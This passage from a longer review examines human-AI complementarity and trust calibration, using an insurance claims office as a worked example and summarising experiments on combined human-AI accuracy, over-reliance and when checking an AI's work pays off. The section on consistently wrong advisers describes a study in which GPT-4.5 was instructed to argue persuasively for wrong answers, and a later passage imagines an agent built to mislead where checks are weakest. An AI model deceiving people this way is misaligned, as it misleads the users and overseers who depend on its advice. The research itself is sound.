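The paper also reports on 4,000 pairs in which a formula combined the answers of people and image-recognition models. Pairs below the threshold gained 4.2 percentage points over their better member, and those above it gained a statistically insignificant 0.3. People working with the models may gain less than the formula did.

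Dividing cases well between a person and an AI also requires knowing where each is better. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) analyses rules for dividing cases, assuming that both partners are calibrated at least on average within some grouping of cases. The best rule gives a case to the person whenever the person is more likely than the AI to be right. The more expert the person, the finer the distinctions the office has to make to follow this rule.

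Nalisnick and colleagues show that this is impossible when the person relies on information the rule can't use. A handler who has just spoken to a claimant may know that the agent is wrong, but a rule based on the file can't use that conversation. This is a problem because such private information is one of the best reasons to involve a handler. Nalisnick and colleagues also cite a proof that, apart from trivial rules such as always following the same partner, no fixed rule for combining calibrated confidence is guaranteed to do at least as well as the worse partner.

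### What the experiments found

In experiments, people working with AI have on average done better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The best-known summary of the evidence, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. The combinations scored −0.23 compared with the better of the two alone (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07) and 0.64 compared with people alone.

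The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). The insurance office belongs to the second group because its agent is more accurate.

In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people worked on different tasks with an AI that was right 73% of the time. On fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the team 69%. On bird pictures, people alone scored 81% and the team 90%. If the errors had been independent, a team that always followed whichever partner was right would have scored about 88% on the reviews and 95% on the birds. The bird teams came much closer to that score.

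Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. A simpler reason may also be that the person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, which probably kept the team's result close to the person's own level. If the person is better than the AI, a little good advice is enough for the team to outperform both, but if the AI is better, the person has to rely mostly on its advice just to match it.

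The effect of combining people and AI also depended on the type of task. It was negative for decisions between fixed options (g = −0.27) and positive for creating things such as text or images (g = 0.19). The positive effect is based on only 34 results and could be chance, although the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

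The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so they provide little direct evidence about current agents. If AI has since overtaken people on more tasks, more teams will now be in the group that lost ground, unless people have also become better at using AI. Results also varied greatly between experiments, and the moderators explain only part of the variation.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that participants usually had no chance to learn. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only ten studies gave feedback in any condition.

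Studies with feedback had somewhat better results, and the difference was clearest when the AI also explained itself. With explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse than the better partner (g = −0.31). With both, g was 0.30, although this estimate rests on only 24 results and its 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. People may find an explanation hard to use if they never learn whether it was right. The income-prediction experiment by Behzad and colleagues also fits this pattern. Its participants learned the outcome each time, and those who saw the AI's confidence did better on average than either the AI or people without advice.

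None of the studies varied feedback deliberately, so some other feature of the studies that gave feedback could explain the difference. Feedback may also be hard to provide in an insurance office. A claimant who was wrongly refused might appeal months later, but someone who was paid for a fraudulent claim is unlikely to report it.

More recent tests have also found little complementarity. For *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected answers from GPT-5-mini and over 420 people to questions on specialist knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. On the 952 test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. The best method of choosing between the two answers by confidence scored 69.3%, which is about four more correct answers than the model gave alone.

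People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, while the model was right and people wrong on about 28%. To beat the model alone, a rule for choosing between their answers had to pick correctly in more than three-quarters of the cases where only one was right. The model's confidence couldn't guide such a rule because it was too similar for right and wrong answers. On the questions about deception, confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. A good rule could have helped most on some of these questions, because that was where the errors differed most, with people noticing social manipulation and the model noticing technical threats.

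Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the questions where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. Most of the benefit therefore came from accepting good suggestions rather than catching mistakes.

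The participants were members of the public, and experts might well have corrected the model more often. The study tested only one small model, which is no longer current. It was also far too small a study to reliably detect a gain of 0.4 points.

### Evidence counted twice

Some of the available gain disappears because people combine their own judgement with the AI's badly. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them. Its predictions did not improve their average performance, but the clinical history did. (Accuracy here means agreement with a panel of five experienced radiologists, because most chest conditions have no definitive test.)

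*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) reports a similarly small effect. The 227 radiologists averaged 90.09% accuracy without AI and 90.61% with it. Among equally well-calibrated radiologists, the more accurate ones gained less from AI.

The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study moved their estimates towards the AI's predictions. They did better when the AI was highly confident and worse when it was uncertain. In the model that best fits this pattern, radiologists give the AI's predictions too little weight and treat them as independent of their own reading, even though both come partly from the same X-ray. Underweighting alone loses some of the AI's benefit but still leaves a person better off than working without it. Treating shared evidence as independent, known as correlation neglect, can leave them worse off.

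Suppose an insurance claims handler initially thinks a claim is equally likely to be fraudulent or honest. An odd invoice is four times as likely if the claim is fraudulent, but what the claimant says on the telephone is six times as likely if it is honest. The odds of fraud are then 4 to 6, a probability of 40%, and the handler approves the claim. Now suppose an AI agent that has seen only the invoice reports odds of 4 to 1 for fraud. Its report adds no new evidence, but a handler who treats it as new multiplies the odds by four again, gets 16 to 6, a probability of 73%, and rejects the claim.

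A handler who distrusts the agent may avoid this mistake, because one error partly cancels the other. If the handler gives the agent's report only a quarter of its proper weight (multiplying the odds by the fourth root of 4, about 1.41), they put the probability of fraud at 49% and still let the claim through.

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, built a general model of this situation. A person who entirely neglects correlation decides according to the sign of:

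`person's evidence + β × AI's evidence`

Evidence is measured in log-odds, and β is the weight the person gives the AI's evidence, with 1 meaning no discount. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. A weak AI can make the person less accurate than they were alone if λ is greater than 1 − β/2, which is one half when the person gives the AI full weight. A sufficiently strong AI is more accurate alone than with the person, because the person only adds noise. At strengths between these two, the team is more accurate than either the person or the AI alone, but this range narrows as overlap grows.

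Under this model, the agent in the insurance office has about 1.47 times as much evidence as the handler. A handler who gives the agent full weight but neglects the overlap would be more accurate than the agent only if the handler already had less than 57% of the agent's evidence. If the handler gave the agent the weight Kong and colleagues found in their data, β = 0.285, the limit would fall to about 30%. So distrust can protect a person from a weak AI but hurts the team more when the AI is strong. These figures assume that the two answers are equally likely beforehand and that the evidence follows bell curves, and neither assumption is likely to hold exactly for insurance claims.

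The data came from ChatBench, an experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions alone and then saw a response from either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Accuracy rose from 61% to 82% on average. People with GPT-4o reached 85.1%, below the 88.4% GPT-4o scored alone, while people with Llama did about as well as Llama alone. The overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, so double-counting can't have done much harm, and the data also ruled out complete correlation neglect. Underweighting GPT-4o's answers seems to have been a larger problem. Kong and colleagues calculated that a rule with better-calibrated trust would have followed GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements instead of 70%, adding 2.6 points to accuracy.

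The same kind of rule would have made people working with Llama 1.4 points worse. The rule used only people's confidence and the model's average accuracy on the question, while the people themselves could read the answer and judge whether it made sense. Telling people to trust AI more is therefore bad general advice.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence properly, most cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI assistance. The AI was a 2019 image classifier that gave probabilities, so radiologists had no reasoning to inspect. Another option is to change the AI. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Moehring suggests that a slightly less accurate AI could help a team more if it learned from information the person doesn't have.

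### An agent that agrees and an agent that corrects

An agent that supplies what the handler lacks will sometimes contradict the handler, and people tend to lose trust in an AI that contradicts them when they feel sure. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* models the conflict. When a person's confidence is above some threshold, they keep their own answer. Otherwise they follow the AI with probability:

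`r = 1 − share of the person's confident cases in which the AI disagreed`

Suppose the handler is confident about 700 claims and gets 30 of them wrong, and is unsure about another 300 and gets 70 of them wrong. One agent agrees with the handler on all 700 and gets 20 of the 300 wrong. The handler always follows it when unsure, so the team makes 30 + 20 = 50 mistakes. A second agent also gets 20 of the 300 wrong but gets all 700 right, so it contradicts the handler 30 times. The handler overrules it each time and then follows it on only 96% of the unsure claims, so the team makes about 52 mistakes. The second agent is the slightly worse adviser, even though it would make only 20 mistakes alone and the first would make 50.

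The drawback is small in this example because the second agent disagrees only when the handler is wrong. It grows if the agent is also wrong on claims the handler finds easy, which can happen when developers train a model to concentrate on the hard ones. The paper proves, for a simple class of models whose two goals conflict, that each further gain in agreement reduces accuracy by a larger amount where the person needs help.

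The paper's remedy is to train one model to agree with the person and another to correct them, then show the person advice from whichever model is more confident. The paper tested this on pictures of everyday objects, which people recognise easily, and of dog breeds, which are harder. People alone were right 65.1% of the time.

| Type of AI | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for its own accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
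| Trained to agree | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Trained to correct | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| One model trained for the team's result | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two models, with the more confident one advising | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The person and the pair of models made the best team, but the pair did better without the person. Complementarity appeared only with the model trained to correct and the single model trained for the team's result. The researchers simulated the team decisions from data on people's accuracy and confidence, so the results depend on the formula for r being roughly right, and real people sometimes change their minds even when they feel sure.

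Another drawback of the remedy is that a model which learns to agree with confident handlers also learns to agree with them when they are wrong. The trust it gains by agreeing is a poor guide to the quality of its advice on difficult claims.

### Dividing the work in breast screening

An organisation can give a person and an AI different parts of the work instead of having them decide every case together. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that did this with a division fixed in advance. The average result was positive (g = 0.22) but too uncertain to rule out a loss.

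A large Swedish trial has since provided better evidence. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) compared AI-supported screening with the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. The trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to one of the two methods, according to the ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. In the AI group, software first sorted the mammograms by risk. One radiologist read those with low or intermediate risk and two read those with high risk, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The software also gave the radiologists decision support.

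The medical reference service Epocrates reports that screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the rate of cancers found between screenings as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference was not statistically significant, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that screening with AI was no worse. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* summarises an earlier analysis of the trial, which found that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44.2% with AI.

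This way of working avoids some of the difficulties in the radiology experiment. Software picked out the mammograms where a second opinion was most likely to be worth the time, a radiologist still read every mammogram, and nobody had to weigh an AI's judgement against their own to decide who should read what. However, radiologists had to interpret the software's decision support, and the trial can't separate the effect of that support from the effect of the sorting.

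The Swedish trial also doesn't prove complementarity, because no group had AI alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* also describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which AI alone detected 98% as many cancers as two radiologists, which met that study's test for being no worse. The Swedish trial does show that the new arrangement was better than the existing one, which was probably more useful for a screening programme to know.

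### Objections to complementarity as a goal

*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) sets out four objections to treating complementarity as the standard for human–AI teams. One is that complementarity lacks a theory. Researchers can point to differences in what people and AI know and can do, but these differences don't explain how two judgements become one good decision.

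Complementarity can also be seen only in hindsight. The office needs the auditor's answers to know whether the team beat the agent, and a handler can't use that result to decide whom to believe about the current claim. The result may no longer hold after the next update.

Complementarity also depends only on how the team performs relative to its members. Two terrible decision-makers achieve it if they do slightly better together than either does alone, and a team can achieve it overall while doing worse than the agent alone for a particular group of claimants.

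Finally, it doesn't account for the size of the gain or the cost of achieving it. Suppose the handler reads all 1,000 claims quickly, then fully reviews the 148 disagreements and gets 96% of them right. The team makes about 12 mistakes instead of the agent's 60, which saves $9,600 at $200 per mistake. But the handler's time costs about $11,300, so the office would have done better with the agent alone.

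Ferrario and colleagues reply that complementarity is useful as evidence. They draw on computational reliabilism, the philosophical view that people are justified in accepting the output of a computational process if the process is reliable, meaning it usually gives adequate results for the task. They treat the person and the AI as a single process. When a claimant or a regulator asks why they should accept the office's decisions, the office can cite its record of complementarity as part of the answer, alongside validation, staff training, fairness audits and monitoring after updates.

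On this account, complementarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for a reliable team. If the agent never made a mistake, a handler who always followed it would form a reliable team with it, even though the team could not outperform the agent. A team that outperforms both of its members may still not be reliable enough to handle claims.

The reply answers the objections about relative accuracy and cost well, because an office no longer has to pursue complementarity for its own sake. It also makes reasonable use of a record of past results, provided the office checks whether the record still applies after the agent changes. It is less convincing on the objection about the lack of theory, because it explains why a good record matters but not how two partners produce one.

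## What it means for trust to be calibrated

How far the handler should rely on the agent for the next claim depends on how likely the agent is to be right about it. The handler can't tell this from the team's past record, and the handler's trust is useful only if it matches that likelihood.

### Matching trust to reliability

Engineers studied this problem in autopilots and factory controllers long before language models existed. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the individual is uncertain and vulnerable, where the agent can be a machine or a person. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Overtrust exceeds the machine's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them.

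When trust is poorly calibrated, people can rely on automation too much, which Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called misuse, or neglect it, which they called disuse. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to step in when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

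Parasuraman and Riley attribute much disuse of automation to false alarms, which become more common when designers don't account for how rare the danger is. Suppose one insurance claim in 1,000 is fraudulent, and a detector flags every fraudulent claim along with 5% of honest ones. About 98% of its warnings will be false, and a claims handler may soon ignore them all.

Trust can match an agent's average accuracy and still be wrong for every case. Suppose 48 of the agent's 60 mistakes fall among 200 claims that the handler can recognise, such as those with handwritten invoices. The agent is then right on 76% of those claims and 98.5% of the other 800. A handler who expects it to be right 94% of the time is correct overall, but expects 18 percentage points too much on the claims with handwritten invoices and 4.5 too little on the rest, so the handler needs a different level of trust for each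 group.

Lee and See therefore add further requirements. One is resolution, which is how precisely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. It is the counterpart of discrimination in an agent's stated confidence. Trust also has to be specific to a function, so that success at one task doesn't earn the agent trust on another, and it has to follow changes over time, such as an update that moves the error boundary.

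A questionnaire that asks for one overall trust rating can't detect any of this. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) criticises the widespread use of such ratings, because calibration is a relationship between trust and the system's actual capability. Two handlers might both rate their trust at six out of seven even though only one of them knows about the handwritten invoices.

Trust can also match reliability by accident. According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), the research tradition that began with industrial automation counts trust as appropriate only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. A handler who expects 94% accuracy because the agent writes fluently may be right, but would expect the same of a much less accurate agent that wrote equally well.

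### Over-reliance, under-reliance and luck

Over-reliance and under-reliance describe what people do, regardless of what they believe. Researchers often define over-reliance as following wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls this outcome-graded reliance and argues that it is a poor standard. Nobody can apply it until the outcome is known, and it can lead to opposite judgments of identical decisions. Suppose a lender follows an AI's advice to approve two identical loan applications. If one borrower repays and the other defaults, the lender's reliance was appropriate in the first case and inappropriate in the second under this standard.

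Some researchers prefer a strategy-graded standard, which judges a person's policy for when to follow the AI rather than the outcome of each decision. Under this standard, a person should follow the AI whenever they can expect it to do better than they would. Someone who is right 60% of the time and unsure of the answer should follow an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even though it will occasionally be wrong. A person who overrules the AI on a coin toss has a bad policy, even if they get lucky and turn out to be right.

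A person's expectations of an agent depend on the information they use. A handler who knows only the overall records should always follow the agent, and the team will then do no better than the agent alone. A handler who also uses details of the case can do better. Fok and Weld give the example of photographers who normally trust a camera's automatic exposure but override it in snow. The advice itself can also be informative. If the agent hardly ever approves a bad claim, the handler can accept its approvals and examine its refusals.

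Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, make the strategy-graded idea precise:

`reliance level = probability of following the AI, given that it disagrees with the person`

A person over-relies on an AI if they follow its recommendations more often than an ideal decision-maker with the same information would, and under-relies if they follow them less often. Even someone who follows the AI at the right rate can follow it in the wrong cases, so Guo and colleagues measure the resulting loss separately.

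If the handler's and the agent's errors are independent, the agent is right on 94 of their 148 disagreements. If the files also contain enough information to settle every disagreement, the ideal handler follows the agent on those 94 claims, a reliance level of 64%. A handler who follows the agent on 94 of the disputed claims chosen at random has the same reliance level but settles only about 79 of the 148 correctly. With the six claims that both get wrong, the team makes about 75 mistakes, compared with 60 for the agent alone. This handler neither over-relies nor under-relies on the agent overall, so the whole loss comes from failing to tell which disputed claims the agent has right.

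Scores based on outcomes can hide poorly calibrated trust. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested whether people relied on an AI more appropriately when they saw separate advice for each type of data, together with explanations. Their score rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, but only because they followed the AI more often, not because they had become better at spotting its mistakes. The AI was right 75% of the time, so someone who accepted all its advice without reading it would have scored 75%.

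### When a check is worth its cost

Following the agent or overruling it are not the only choices, because the handler can also spend time checking. Let p be the chance that the agent's decision is wrong, c the chance that a check catches the mistake, L the loss from an uncaught mistake, and k the cost of the check. Without a check, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the office pays k and still loses L whenever the check misses a mistake, for an expected total of k + p × (1 − c) × L. The check is worth making if the second amount is smaller, which simplifies to:

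`p × c × L > k`

Suppose the office's 1,000 claims are now larger, and each mistake costs $500. A 15-minute check costs $15 and catches 70% of mistakes.

| Claims checked | Cost of checking | Mistakes caught, on average | Loss prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | $15,000 | 42 | $21,000 | $6,000 |
| The 200 with handwritten invoices | $3,000 | 33.6 | $16,800 | $13,800 |
| The other 800 | $12,000 | 8.4 | $4,200 | −$7,800 |

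Checking a claim breaks even when the chance of a mistake is about 4.3%. The error rate is 24% for handwritten claims and 1.5% for the others, so only the handwritten ones are worth checking. A handler who knows only the overall error rate of 6% would check everything and give up $7,800 of the possible gain. If a mistake cost $200, as it did on the office's smaller claims, the same handler would check nothing, although checking the handwritten claims would still be worthwhile.

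Under the best of these policies, about 26 mistakes get through, including 12 on claims that nobody opens. Checking every claim would catch 8.4 more, but it would cost another $12,000, or about $1,430 for each extra mistake caught, to prevent losses of $500 each. A checker with limited time can therefore be right to leave some mistakes uncaught. The office should check every claim only if the average cost of a mistake, including harm to claimants, is above $1,430.

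*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a rule of the same form for chains of AI agents, where one agent's mistake can pass to the next. It also covers the choice between a light check and a thorough one, which depends on the extra cost and the extra mistakes caught. Suppose a full review costs $36, which is $21 more than the light check, and catches 90% of mistakes, which is 20 percentage points more. On the handwritten claims, the extra mistakes caught are worth 0.24 × 0.20 × $500 = $24 per claim, slightly more than the extra cost. The paper adds that even a perfect check has limited value if the next step is likely to introduce a new mistake.

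The simple rule assumes that checking never makes a decision worse. But in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people who overrode the AI were more than twice as likely to introduce a mistake as to correct one. If the handler wrongly overturned 1% of the agent's correct decisions, the gain from checking all 1,000 claims would fall from $6,000 to $1,300. Checking only the handwritten claims would still gain about $13,000, because the handler would have fewer correct decisions to overturn.

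An office can also make the AI's answers easier to check. Fok and Weld argue that an AI's explanation improves decisions only as far as it helps a person verify the answer. If an AI says that a maze has a way out, a person would have to solve the maze to be sure, but if the AI draws the path, they can check it at a glance. Most explanations in the studies they reviewed listed the factors that influenced the AI, which doesn't show whether its answer is right.

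*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about programmers who review AI-written code. A reviewer who skims is weighing the effort of checking against its benefits, and skimming may be rational if the consequences of a missed defect seem remote. The paper describes research in which people engaged more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of a mistake were more obvious. If the insurance agent cited the exact invoice line and policy clause behind each decision, a check might cost $3 instead of $15. Checking even the low-risk claims would then be worthwhile, as long as each check was still 70% likely to catch a mistake.

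### Advisers who are consistently wrong

To use the rule, the handler has to know roughly how often the agent is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how well people learn this from experience. In four experiments, participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, then discussed five of them with an adviser.

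In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, which the researchers told to argue for whichever answer they assigned it. It was right on all, half or none of the first four questions. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer.

| Experiment | Told the right answer after each question? | Switched after adviser was always right | After half right | After always wrong |
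|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 123 students, unsure of their fifth answer | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: 128 students, unsure of their fifth answer | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: 420 students, confident and correct | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: the same experiment | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4: 386 US adults, mostly confident | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

The third experiment is the strongest test of feedback, because the researchers assigned it at random. With feedback, participants followed the consistently wrong adviser much less than the consistently right one. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no reliable difference. The gap between 48% and 38% was not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that people preferred the wrong adviser.

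The figures for the third experiment come from participants who talked with the adviser. Others saw only a one-line hint giving its answer. When the hint group received feedback, 25% switched after a record of correct hints and 6% after a record of wrong ones. Without feedback, 19% and 16% switched. People may therefore learn how reliable an AI adviser is much as they learn how reliable any other clue is, although conversation was far more persuasive overall than the hints.

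The fourth experiment used GPT-5 or another participant as the adviser. The table shows the results for GPT-5. A good record made a human adviser only slightly more persuasive, 51% against 45%, which could be chance. (How people respond to the same mistake from a person and from an AI is a separate question.)

In the third experiment, the adviser's fifth answer was always wrong, and 67% of the participants who had learned to trust it gave up a correct answer that they had been about 95% sure of. Many of them may still have acted sensibly by Fok and Weld's strategy-graded standard, because the adviser had been right on all four earlier questions, including two where they had been confident and wrong. Calibrated trust gives better results over many decisions, but it can't stop people from following a reliable adviser when it makes its first mistake.

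Participants' trust in the adviser mostly started high and fell when feedback exposed mistakes. In the fourth experiment, participants sided with GPT-5 in 83% of first-round disagreements, before they had any evidence of its quality.

Without feedback, participants resisted some false claims. In the third experiment's first four rounds, they sided with the adviser in 81% of disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But participants who rejected its false claims didn't become more sceptical of it later. Jones and colleagues suggest that these participants were sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

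Even people who recognise that an adviser is unreliable may keep following it. After four wrong answers in the first experiment, participants rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% switched to its answer on the fifth question. Most had little confidence in their own answer to that question, which probably partly explains why so many switched. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes feedback that leaves beliefs unchanged, feedback that changes them too little, and feedback that changes beliefs but not reliance. More evidence of the agent's mistakes might help a handler who hasn't noticed them, but one who already distrusts the agent and still follows it may need a clear rule about what to do.

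The experiments don't show how often ordinary AI advice misleads people. The researchers told the models to deceive, the conversations were short, and participants earned nothing for correct answers. Few real agents are wrong every time, but one that is wrong 6% of the time should be harder to judge without feedback, because it makes far fewer mistakes for people to notice.

### When outcomes arrive late or never

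Jones and colleagues point out that clear, immediate feedback is rare outside a laboratory. Results may take months, depend on many things besides the advice, or never arrive. People also tend to consult AI about things they don't know, which makes it hard for them to notice its mistakes.

Incomplete feedback can be worse than none if it makes the agent look better than it is. Suppose the agent's 60 mistakes consist of 20 wrong refusals and 40 wrong payments. Half of the wrongly refused claimants appeal, and nobody who receives too much money complains. The handler hears of only ten mistakes in 1,000 claims and concludes that the agent is wrong 1% of the time. At that rate, a $15 check prevents an average loss of only $3.50, so the handler, applying the rule correctly to a bad estimate, stops checking. At the true rate of 6%, a check prevents an average loss of $21, which is more than it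 costs.

The office can create its own feedback by having the auditor check a random sample of claims. In a sample of 200, the auditor would find about 12 mistakes, whereas appeals would reveal about two. The sample has to be random because the claims people complain about aren't typical.

Random checks also show whether the agent has changed, a benefit the checking rule leaves out. A handler who never opens the 800 low-risk claims won't notice if an update makes the agent unreliable on them. Checking 50 of them at random would cost $750 and usually turn up one mistake or none. If the agent's error rate on these claims had risen from 1.5% to 24%, the sample would contain about 12 mistakes and the handler would catch about eight, but a rise to 4% could easily go unnoticed.

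### Delegating before seeing the answer

In Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants saw the adviser's answer before deciding whether to accept it. When people let an agent act by itself, they have to decide before seeing what it does. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied both kinds of decision in *AI, Take the Wheel*, using a trivia tournament with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. Over 24 matches, they recorded 387 decisions about whether to delegate and 1,440 about whether to adopt an agent's answer.

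In the delegation rounds, any player or agent could interrupt a question to answer it. A wrong interruption lost points and barred the whole team from answering that question. Teams could mute an agent for the rest of the game, and eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have with their agents left active. But only 9% of mutings came at the best moment, and 73% came too late.

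That comparison is harsh, because Gor and colleagues calculated the best moment with perfect knowledge of every question and every agent's behaviour. A team normally has no reason to mute an agent until it sees the agent fail, so even a good policy will often look late in hindsight. The teams still achieved 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight.

In the other rounds, the players gave an answer, saw answers from two agents with confidence scores and explanations, and then made a final choice. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. At least one of the two agents was right on 77.6% of questions, so the teams did better than they could have by always picking the better of the two agents' answers.

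Under-reliance was more common than over-reliance. Players missed 3.9% of their chances to replace a wrong answer with an agent's correct one, and gave up a correct answer for an agent's wrong one 1.7% of the time. When one of the agents agreed with the players' wrong answer, under-reliance rose to 64.5%. The agreement seems to have reassured them. Confidence scores were close to useless for deciding who was right when players and agents disagreed.

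Over the tournament, the players' success in choosing the right agent when the agents disagreed rose from 27.1% to 75%. The players were experts who could see the agents' results as they played, and the question writers had deliberately combined things people are good at with things AI is good at. An insurance handler might improve in the same way if soon told which decisions were wrong, but probably not just by reading another thousand claims.

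### Whether "trust" is the right word

Some philosophers object to speaking of trust in machines at all, and one critic calls trust in AI "conceptual nonsense". *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reviews the argument. Trusting a person involves more than predicting their behaviour. It assumes that they can be moved by goodwill or respond to a commitment, and you may feel betrayed if they let you down. On this view, an AI has no such motives, so people can rely on it only as they rely on a chair.

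The objection matters in practice because an office that says its agent betrayed its trust may draw attention away from the people who built the agent, bought it and decided not to check its work. Everett and colleagues also describe concerns that companies use the label "trustworthy AI" to appear responsible without accepting real obligations.

Everett and colleagues reply that trust in AI is psychologically real even if the philosophers are right. People apply social expectations to machines, and they find it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". This gives psychologists a good reason to study that trust, but it doesn't show that it is justified, since people can be wrong about what a machine is.

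Calibrated reliance is a better answer because it keeps the useful part of trust without assuming goodwill. The checking rule depends only on how likely a mistake is, how likely a check is to catch it, how much harm the mistake would do, and how much time and effort the check takes. Replacing "trust" with "expected reliability" would lead to the same decisions. "Expected reliability" also applies when an AI agent estimates how reliable a person is, whether or not the agent has attitudes.

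Some questions about motive still matter because they help predict mistakes. Lee and See say that trust should depend on a system's purpose as well as its performance and how it works. If a supplier designed the agent to reduce payouts, its mistakes are likely to be wrong refusals, so the handler should check refusals first. Jones and colleagues' participants were poor at judging motive. Even when they recognised that the adviser was often wrong, they thought it was about as likely to be making honest errors as to have been told to mislead them. Honest errors may occur anywhere, but an agent built to mislead could be wrong mainly where a check is least likely to catch it.

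## How people react to the same mistake by a person and by an AI

Suppose the handler mistakes damage from a burst pipe for flood damage, which the policy excludes, and refuses the claim. The agent makes the same mistake on a similar claim. The office manager hears about both mistakes and has to decide how far to trust the handler and the agent with the next burst-pipe claim.

### When unequal treatment is rational

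The mistake may be a slip, which does little to predict how the next claim will go, or it may come from a misunderstanding that will cause mistakes on every claim of that kind. Suppose the manager initially thinks the handler and the agent each have a 5% chance of misunderstanding burst pipes and getting all such claims wrong. Without the misunderstanding, they get these claims wrong at their usual rates, 10% for the handler and 6% for the agent. Under Bayes' rule, one mistake raises the chance of a misunderstanding to 34% for the handler and 47% for the agent. The agent's figure rises more because the agent makes fewer slips, so a mistake it makes is more likely to come from a misunderstanding.

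The table shows how many mistakes the manager should then expect in 100 more burst-pipe claims. The last column assumes that someone explains the policy, and that this removes a misunderstanding 80% of the time.

| | Before the mistake | After it, with no correction | After it, with a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handler | 15 | 41 | 16 |
| Agent | 11 | 50 | 15 |

Whether anyone corrects the mistake matters far more than who made it. In practice, a person is more likely to be corrected without anyone planning it. For example, a colleague might mention the policy to a claims handler over lunch, and the handler then gets the next claim right. The agent will probably keep making the mistake until someone changes its instructions.

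Copies are another reason to treat the two differently. If ten copies of the agent share 1,000 burst-pipe claims, they all have the misunderstanding or none do, and the manager should expect about 499 mistakes. If ten handlers share the claims and only one has erred, the expected number is about 172. (This assumes that the handlers' misunderstandings are independent. If they all learned the policy from the same faulty manual, they are more like copies.)

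These arguments justify a larger loss of trust only for burst-pipe claims. They don't justify taking the agent off stolen-bicycle claims, where it may still be better than the handler. They are also weaker if the auditor has already tested the agent on many burst-pipe claims. An agent that made 60 mistakes in 1,000 claims will make another sooner or later, so a manager learns almost nothing new from seeing one.

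### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

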